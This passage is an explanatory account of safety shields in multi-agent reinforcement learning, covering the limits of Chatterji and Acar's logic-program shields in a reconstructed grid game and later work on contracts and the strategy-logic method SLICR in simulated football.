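Chatterji and Acar acknowledge that the computation needed to solve the logic programs grows quickly with the numbers of states and actions, which also makes the learning algorithms slow to tune. Experts also have to write the rules in advance, and those rules may not suit changing or unforeseen situations. The grid comparison shows the difficulty of relying on handwritten rules on a small scale, because the strong shield worked better but needed more of them. Chatterji and Acar suggest that future systems should learn and update their own constraints. They also note that their grid game is a reconstruction, since the code for Peysakhovich and Lerer's original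 is not public, and that the two sets of results should not be compared directly.

As of October 2026, the University of Amsterdam's list of Chatterji's publications contained no later paper on shields in games, but other researchers have worked on related problems. Adalat and colleagues' contracts help when separate shields would rule out the best joint behaviour. The rule against hunting hares does not need such contracts, because an agent can follow it without knowing what its partner will do.

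*SLICR* (2026) guides multi-agent learning with formulae of strategy logic, so the required behaviour can depend on the other agents' strategies. In simulated football, agents did better when the formula let them choose a strategy in response to the other agents' strategies than when it required one strategy that worked against all of them. Removing the method's shield worsened performance at every proportion of irrational strategies tested.
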